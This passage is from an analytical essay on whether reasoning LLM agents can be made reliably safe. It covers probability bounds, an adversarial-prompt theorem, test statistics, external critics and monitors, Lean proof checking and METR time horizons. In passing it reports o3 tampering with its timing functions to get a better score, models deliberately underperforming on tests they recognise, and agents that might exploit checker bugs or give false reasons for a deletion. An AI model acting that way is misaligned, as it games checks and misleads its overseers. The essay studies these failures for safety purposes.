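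A more basic problem is that *N*²·*d* covers only processing the prompt and choosing one token. The model repeats the process for each token it generates, as the Sikkas describe, so its total work grows with the length of its output. In practice the software stores earlier results, so the model only has to compare each new token with those before it. Processing a 1,000-token prompt takes about a million comparisons. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning adds about 60 million, and generating 100,000 adds about 5 billion. A bound that depends only on the length of the prompt therefore cannot limit what a reasoning model computes.

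The Sikkas anticipate this reply and give two reasons to doubt it, though they call these intuitive and leave a rigorous analysis for later. One is that each reasoning step still gets the same limited computation, and a single step may need more. But a model can often split a hard step into easier ones, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve every problem in P. The Sikkas also accept that several LLMs working together can do more than one alone. A single model that runs thousands of times on its own earlier output gains computation in much the same way.

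The other reason for this view, which is correct, is that token budgets are far too small for many tasks. A set of 20 items has about a million subsets, and a set of 30 has about a billion, so a model limited to a million tokens cannot write out all the subsets of the larger set, however well it reasons. Every token budget rules out some computations in this way.

Ordinary computers face the same kind of limit, and a model that reaches it need not make a false statement. It could reply that the list is too long to write out. More important for safety, many harmful actions need almost no computation. An agent can delete a database with one short command, and deciding not to may only require following an instruction in its prompt. The Sikkas' theorem does not show that a model must get such a decision wrong.

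### Probabilities that never reach zero

At any temperature above zero, softmax gives every token a positive probability. The probability of a finite text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. The model therefore has some chance of producing any finite text, including one that makes the harness delete a database. This argument requires no assumption about how errors accumulate or how hard a task is.

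Reasoning cannot remove this chance. An action still has a positive probability after every reasoning text the model might write, so its average probability over those texts is also positive. Good reasoning can make the probability much smaller, but it can also rise if the reasoning contains an error, such as the false claim that a deletion is only a test.

A positive probability can be extremely small. If a harmful command is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of one in a million, the whole command has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and in practice no agent will produce it by chance. The argument that a harmful command always has a positive probability applies equally to an agent that produces the command once in every hundred runs, so by itself it cannot distinguish a dangerous agent from one that is safe for all practical purposes.

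Some tokens have no chance of being sampled. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude unlikely tokens, and rounding can turn a tiny probability into zero, since a standard 32-bit number cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Neither exclusion guarantees safety, because a harmful token with a high enough score can still be sampled. Software outside the model can block a particular action regardless of its score, but then the guarantee comes from that software and not from the reasoning.

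Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. The optimum again multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its reward, *e*^(*r*/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. This factor is positive for any finite reward, so this training can make a harmful output rarer but cannot reduce its probability to zero. Suppose the original model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 tries, and training gives that output a reward of −1 and every other output 0. With *λ* at 0.1, the optimum makes the harmful output about 22,000 times rarer, or roughly one in 22 million tries.

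A developer could lower *λ* to reduce the probability further, but that also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between training on an ideal reward and training on an imperfect one grows exponentially with the error in the reward and with 1/*λ*. If the imperfect reward scores a harmful output 0.2 too high, the error multiplies that output's odds by about 7 when *λ* is 0.1 and by about 22,000 when *λ* is 0.02. Lowering *λ* can therefore make a harm that developers missed far more likely, even as it makes the harms they recognise very rare.

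### Hostile prompts

So far the prompt has been fixed, but an attacker can choose it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, this lets an attacker make an improbable behaviour very likely.

They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They then write the model's distribution over texts, before any prompt, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

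$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight *α* of the ill-behaved component may be tiny but must be above zero. Wolf and colleagues also assume that this component keeps behaving badly after any prompt, with an average score of at most some negative number *γ*. Finally, the two components must stay distinguishable. After any amount of text drawn from the ill-behaved component, their predictions for the next sentence must differ on average by more than *β* in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

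Under these assumptions there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, for any small *ε*, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The attack works like updating a belief on new evidence. A sentence typical of the ill-behaved component is much less probable under the well-behaved one, so each such sentence in the prompt shifts weight towards bad behaviour. On average, it multiplies the odds by at least *e*^*β*, which is about 150 when *β* is 5.

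Suppose *α* is one in a billion and *ε* is 0.1. The formula then gives a prompt of five sentences. If training made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than two extra sentences. The same number of extra sentences would defeat a system that samples 1,000 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, because the sampling adds only log 1,000 inside the brackets. These values are within or close to the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, which were 18 to 30 for log(1/*α*) and 5 to 20 for *β*.

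The attack was also tried on Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained to behave well. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so the prompt came from a copy fine-tuned on disagreeable statements. A few sentences were enough to shift the original model towards the same behaviour. Adding a standard instruction to behave well delayed the shift by about one sentence.

The theorem requires a model to contain a component that keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but a model can give every harmful sentence a positive probability, as softmax does, without containing such a component. Wolf and colleagues describe this mixture of components as one possible way to model an LLM, supported by some experiments, and leave it to others to find out how well it describes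 real ones. They also assume that every sentence has a true score, and they guarantee bad behaviour only in the next sentence the model writes.

The experiments predate reasoning models, but the theory suggests why reasoning might help. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies become part of the text and count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. A chain-of-thought in which the model works out why a request is harmful could have the same effect. An attack would then need a longer prompt, but it would still be possible unless the software limited prompt length.

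### Why temperature zero does not help

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the model can still rank a wrong token first. On perfectly deterministic hardware, each prompt then leads to exactly one text and every other text has a probability of zero, so the softmax argument no longer applies.

Suppose a model handles one refund request correctly 60% of the time and another 45% of the time, and each request has only one possible wrong response. With sampling, the model gets 52.5% right on average. If each response is a single token, then at temperature zero it always gets the first request right and the second one wrong, for an average of 50%. Temperature zero barely changes the overall failure rate, but all the failures now occur on the second request.

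A guarantee would require showing that the top-ranked tokens lead to a safe action for every prompt the agent might receive. An agent's prompt includes web pages, tool results and everything earlier in the conversation, so the agent will constantly receive untested prompts. An attacker who finds a prompt that causes an unsafe action can use it again with the same result. Greedy decoding does not stop the attack that Wolf and colleagues describe either, because once the ill-behaved component dominates, the most probable text is bad too.

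Determinism makes failures easier to study, because a developer who can reproduce a harmful action exactly can trace what led to it and check whether a fix works on that prompt. The fix may still fail if a customer words the request differently.

### No guarantee is not the same as frequent failure

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power grids, vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks. It concludes that planners which search over several lines of reasoning, such as tree-of-thought, improve reasoning quality and robustness but "do not, by themselves, provide safety guarantees, accountability, or protection against misuse".

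They rate types of agent on how far the design itself supports each goal:

| Type of agent | Safety | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Search over reasoning steps, such as tree-of-thought | Low | Medium to high |
| Reasoning models | Medium | High |
| Designs that separate reasoning from permission to act | High | High |

The ratings are the engineers' judgements, not measured failure rates. A low safety rating means the design has few explicit safeguards, but an agent of that type could still behave well nearly all the time. Al-Refai and colleagues also warn that stronger reasoning can make the remaining failures more complex and harder to detect, particularly when a model's reasoning is hidden.

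Defenders of reasoning models can fairly reply that human operators can't guarantee safety either. A tired employee can also delete the wrong database, and companies still employ people. The critics' arguments give no reason to think that a reasoning agent would do this more often than a person. To find out, someone has to measure how often each fails, under ordinary conditions and under attack.

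The more widely people use an agent, the lower its rate of catastrophic actions has to be. If the rate is one in a billion tasks, a company whose agent handles 1,000 tasks a day would expect a catastrophic action about every 2,700 years, while a provider whose agents handle a billion tasks a day would expect one every day.

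## The view that assurance must come from checks outside the model

Testing cannot realistically show that an agent's failure rate is as low as one in a billion. People who hold the third view therefore want ordinary software to keep agents safe by checking what they produce or limiting what they can do. Dependable checks are hard to build for the loosely defined jobs people want to give agents.

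### What a clean test record can show

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, it gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the number of clean runs a tester needs:

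| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million to support a limit of one in a million.

Three million runs may be practical for a short task in a simulated environment. If each run takes five minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent working in parallel would finish in about ten days. The same copies would have to run for more than 28 years to support a limit of one in a billion.

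Engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, the extrapolation implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

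Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to safety benchmarks, which give a model prompts designed to draw out harmful text. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, can rule out a harm rate of 1%. But it barely distinguishes a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000, because the first would get a clean result 59% of the time and the second 77%. Kaur finds that better attacks help more than extra prompts. If an attack works 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the benchmark example.

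Making failures more common also reduces the number of test runs needed. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failure. By the rule of three, this shows only that the failure rate is below 0.15%, so a developer cannot tell whether further training made failures rarer. The ALE method reverses the training's change to the model's token scores until failures are frequent enough to count, then uses that higher rate to estimate the trained model's rate. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed relation between the two rates.

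These figures hold only for the conditions tested. An agent's clean record with polite customers is poor evidence of how it will handle an attacker, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that what a test supports can also depend heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure in deployment. Suppose an evaluator divides a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into four milestones, and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record supports that limit for only ten attempts. Both results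 assume that the agent is no better at any milestone in deployment than in the test, which the test cannot verify.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati's alternative is to let the model guess and make other software responsible for correctness. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop for doing this. If a user wants a week in Portugal for under $2,000, the model first helps the user fill in missing details, such as the travel dates, and then writes a candidate plan. Translation modules convert the plan into the formats that a set of critics need, and each critic checks one requirement. One might add up the prices, and another might check that the traveller can reach each station before the train leaves.

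A controller collects the problems the critics find, for example that the hotels put the trip $150 over budget, and adds them to the next prompt. The model then writes a new plan. The loop repeats until a plan passes the critics' checks for every hard requirement or the system runs out of attempts, and the user never receives a plan that failed one of those checks.

Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately limit what people do inside the loop. Experts help write the critics' rules once for each kind of problem, and users clarify what they want once for each request. People don't correct the model round by round, because that takes time and because someone who keeps prompting until the answer is right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

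The guarantee depends on the critics being sound, which means that they never accept a wrong plan. Let *A* be the set of plans that the critics accept, *B* the set of wrong plans, and *p*(*y*) the probability that the model proposes plan *y*. The probability that an accepted plan is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\sum_{y \in A \cap B} p(y)}{\sum_{y \in A} p(y)}$$

If the critics are sound, no plan is in both *A* and *B*, so the top sum is zero whatever probabilities the model assigns. A worse model or a prompt written by an attacker can make acceptable plans rarer but cannot make an accepted plan wrong.

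With an unsound critic, the share of accepted plans that are wrong depends on how often the model proposes correct ones. Suppose a critic accepts every correct plan but also 1% of wrong ones. If half of the model's proposals are correct, about 1% of accepted plans are wrong. If only 1% of its proposals are correct, about half of the plans accepted by the same critic are wrong.

The model still determines how often the loop produces an acceptable plan. Kambhampati and colleagues tested the design on Blocks World, a standard block-stacking planning problem, using a plan checker called VAL as the critic. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of such problems on the first attempt, and up to 15 rounds of objections raised the success rate to 82%. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, the loop solved only about 10% of problems because the model rarely proposed a plausible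 plan. Every plan that VAL accepted was still correct by its rules. The models tested are long out of date, but the argument about soundness does not depend on these percentages.

Translation is a weak point because Kambhampati and colleagues leave much of it to LLMs. If the translated plan differs from the original, the critic has approved only the translation, so the system should carry out the version the critic checked.

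### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it as correct.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. An AI system may have sampled the proof token by token and discarded many failed attempts, but this does not affect whether the kernel accepts the final version.

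The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they reached their verdict. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked from an exported file that could not run code, in case the source contained malicious code.

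*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Nobody had to read 17 million lines or trust the AI's reasoning, but people did have to read the theorem's statement and confirm it was the right one.

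A proof checker is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel was missing a check on one kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

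Since then, developers have built checkers whose own correctness they have proved. One, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the AI model Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language to guard against compiler bugs. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof, but users still have to assume that standard set theory is consistent and that the same bug does not affect both compilers.

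Breitner, who supervised this work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people feared AI agents would look for bugs in Lean instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless asked to. The worry is still reasonable, given that o3 tampered with its own timing functions to get a better score. Random errors might rarely trigger a small flaw in a checker, but a system trained to get its work accepted may learn to find the flaw.

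### Reasoning text is not a record of the computation

An operator could also try to check an agent by reading its chain-of-thought and stopping it if the reasoning looks wrong. Several researchers doubt that the text is good enough evidence for this. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do get better results, but that the text they write does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them. She added that much of the text is not useful and that "you can actually take it out."

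In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory tested the link between a model's reasoning text and its answer. The researchers replaced the model's correct reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. When they trained the model only on correct reasoning texts, it still sometimes wrote invalid reasoning, even if its answer was right. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* relates an analogy from one of Kambhampati's lectures. A person on the phone to a fitness trainer can grunt and announce that the ten crunches are done without having moved, and the trainer cannot tell the difference from the sound.

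The experiment in which rows of dots replaced readable reasoning also supports this view. William Merrill, who worked on both the experiment and the theorem about what intermediate tokens let a transformer compute, told Quanta that there is "no guarantee" the text has to mean anything. The two results are compatible because, in the theorem, each token stores information that later steps retrieve, and a model could store it in a code that people cannot read.

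Another 2025 study, by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested leading open-source reasoning models on benchmark mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal causal effect on the answer. Removing half the steps barely reduced performance.

The remaining steps may still be useful, even when they don't change a particular answer. If a model correctly adds up a column twice, deleting the second sum changes nothing, but it would have mattered if the first had been wrong. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that results on some reasoning tasks, especially from smaller open-source models, may not hold for the newest commercial ones. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains-of-thought.

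Kambhampati compares the reasoning text to mumbling words to jog one's memory. On this account, the tokens make the model more likely to retrieve a good answer, whether or not they describe how it does so. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning encourages faithful reasoning text. Training on outcomes gives a right answer the same reward even if the explanation is misleading.

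The gap could be serious for an agent. Before deleting a database, an agent might write that it has confirmed the database is only a test copy when it hasn't checked. A person reading the log might approve the deletion, but a program that checks the database's label would block it. Reading the reasoning can still catch an agent that writes down a plan to cheat, but an agent may take a harmful action even when its reasoning looks harmless.

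Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what reasoning models can do than how they do it. Mitchell partly agrees. Biologists use AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, although nobody can follow its calculations. But Mitchell wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, especially where people cannot easily check the results.

### What a specification leaves out

A checker guarantees only that its specification is met. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. A careless Lean version allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any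 proof of it. But a careless statement can also be true and much easier to prove than the intended one.

The same post discusses 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, while its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume Lean had checked the main result.

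Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. An AI system that translates an English proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it can change the argument along the way. The Lean version still proves the theorem it states, but it does not show that the English argument is correct.

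Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but most work that people give to agents has no complete specification. A program can check that a trip costs less than $2,000 but not that the traveller will enjoy it. It can run tests on new code, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, who studied agents on chemistry tasks, told Science News that agents are best suited to jobs "where we know exactly what we want."

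Kambhampati and colleagues allow for this by separating hard requirements, such as the budget, from soft ones, such as style. They let LLMs judge the soft requirements and claim soundness only for the hard ones. They compare the result to mission planning at NASA, where each specialist can certify only that they have no objection to a plan. A plan that passes every check may still be bad for a reason nobody checked.

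Another LLM can check whether the agent's proposed action is safe. Such a monitor may catch many mistakes, but it is not sound, because it can accept a harmful action. Adding more monitors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that two monitors each miss one harmful action in 1,000. Together they would miss only one in a million if their errors were independent, but still one in 1,000 if they always missed the same actions.

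Butler and Finelli make the same point about programs that people wrote separately. They cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than they would expect if the versions failed independently. There is even less reason to assume that two LLMs trained on much the same data fail independently. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which proposes checks for a caregiving robot, assumes that layers built on one LLM tend to fail together. Its check on the robot's physical movements uses a separate mathematical model instead.

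### Permission limits

Defenders of external checks reply that an operator can limit the damage an agent does without defining success. Deciding which customers deserve a refund requires judgement, but a payment system can refuse any refund that exceeds $100 or would take the day's total above $5,000. If that software works and the agent cannot change its settings, the agent cannot refund more than $5,000 in a day, however badly it reasons.

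Limits also make test results more useful. After 3,000 clean runs, the operator can be 95% confident that the agent makes a wrong refund in at most about one request in 1,000. With a cap of $100, the expected loss is at most about ten cents per request. If customers start behaving differently or an attacker finds a prompt that works, the ten-cent estimate no longer holds, but the $5,000 limit still applies.

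The same approach works for files and databases. An agent with read-only access to a company's live database cannot delete it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of AI-written Lean, the author first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because in theory the code could have deleted all the other files. The code could not reach those files from the sandbox, so the author did not need to know what it would do.

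Software that enforces permissions can have bugs too, but it is usually much simpler than an agent, and engineers can sometimes prove things about it. According to the Lean website, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this for Cedar, the language its customers use to write rules about who may do what. Engineers use Lean to prove security properties of a formal model of Cedar, but only tests check that the software in use matches that model.

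In physical systems, blocking an action can itself be dangerous. A power grid still has to be controlled after software rejects an agent's command. Al-Refai and colleagues describe safety standards that require engineers to define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback. For a grid, the fallback might be a conventional controller that is less efficient but well understood.

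Every limit also stops some legitimate work. A customer who is owed $150 has to wait for a person to approve the refund if it is above the agent's limit. Loosening limits makes the agent more useful but allows more damage. An agent can also do harm using only permitted actions. For example, one that may read customer records and send email can send the records to a stranger. The operator could block email to unfamiliar addresses, but then the agent could not write to new customers.

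## Whether errors compound over long tasks or get repaired

How much an operator has to rely on external limits depends partly on whether an agent's errors compound or get repaired over long tasks. In LeCun's formula, every step has the same chance of an unrecoverable error, so long tasks almost always fail. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes could do much better than this, but one whose mistakes lead to further mistakes would do worse.

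### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around and ask how long a task a model can finish at a given success rate. On LeCun's assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to the desired success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives

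$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*H* is the horizon length, in steps:

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude, optimistically, that the length of task a model can finish can keep doubling even as gains in step accuracy shrink. An improvement in step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a benchmark of short questions, but it halves the error rate and so doubles that length.

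Under the formula, requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes the horizon 69 times shorter at any step accuracy.

### The running-sum experiment

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant. To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so that a model could fail only in carrying out the steps. The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. Each turn names words from the dictionary, and the model has to add their values to a running total. If the first turn names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57, and if the second names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), it falls to −39.

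In the basic version, the models got one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy would have to be below 95.5% to produce that result. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers, but they struggled to keep a running total while looking numbers up.

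The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This kept one early mistake from making every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went by, possibly because the text was getting longer or because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented replies were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. But even these models became less accurate as the share of errors increased.

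Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. A formula that assumes a constant error rate was too optimistic for these models.

Self-conditioning disappeared when the researchers turned on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This is good evidence that reasoning improves reliability, although the experiment does not show why thinking mode helped. The reinforcement learning behind this mode may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models handle each turn independently.

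Other results suggest that both a model's training and the history it sees matter. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma3 models. Models without thinking did better when the software showed them only the most recent turns. Limiting the history suits a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total, but an agent debugging a program may need to know what it tried an hour ago.

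Something similar seems to happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and found that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about which step in such a run was wrong and why.

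### How many steps a model can do in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave models long lists of words in a single turn and looked for the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The right-hand column below shows their 2025 results as error rates, calculated with the horizon formula.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
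| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Non-thinking models without chain-of-thought | at most about 6 | 1 in 27 |

The gap between the last row and the others is very large and fits Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about what intermediate tokens add. But if GPT-5's errors were independent, it could complete only about 98 steps at 99% success. The figures are imprecise because the researchers ran each frontier model on only 20 to 50 samples to save money. Companies have also since replaced these models with better ones.

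A transformer could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, without writing out any steps. So the researchers repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrix multiplications, which theorists generally believe a transformer cannot compute in parallel. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

A short computer program would get the running sum right every time, so an agent with a code tool should write one. Sinha and colleagues accept this but point out that some kinds of reasoning are hard to turn into tools, and that the agent still has to call the right tool at each step.

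### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert takes, instead of by number of steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. It then fits a curve relating success rate to human time and reads off the task lengths at 50% and 80% success.

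Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

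Newer models exceed the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

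The table allows a rough test of whether errors compound at a constant rate. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. The actual figures are 17%, 19% and 10%. The gap would make sense if some tasks of a given length were much harder for the agent than others, but the confidence intervals are wide, so this evidence is only suggestive.

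METR ran GPT-5 six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, all six would have come out the same way on only about 3% of the tasks. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from tasks it could not do at all, rather than from random slips that accumulate over a long task.

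Difficulty does not rise evenly with task length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. If the error rate per minute were constant, the longer task would carry 15 times the risk. Fithian concludes that extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

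METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and that the result would be very sensitive to the method and to any broken tasks. For Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, assuming a constant error rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. A logistic curve, the type METR fits, gives about 20 seconds when drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons. Neither number is a usable estimate, so the time horizons provide little information about performance at the success rates a bank or hospital would want.

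Even the 50% time horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rapid improvement is much better established than any one horizon.

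The results also look worse on messier work. OpenAI says that when its staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finish 46% of them, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which puts that estimate at about 12 minutes.

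The comparison is not entirely fair, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to requests that no agent could complete. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible or lack essential information, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, but people at work often assign them. Naam's figures are therefore a better guide to what happens when someone delegates a task than to how often the agent itself makes a mistake.

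### Errors concentrated in a few tokens

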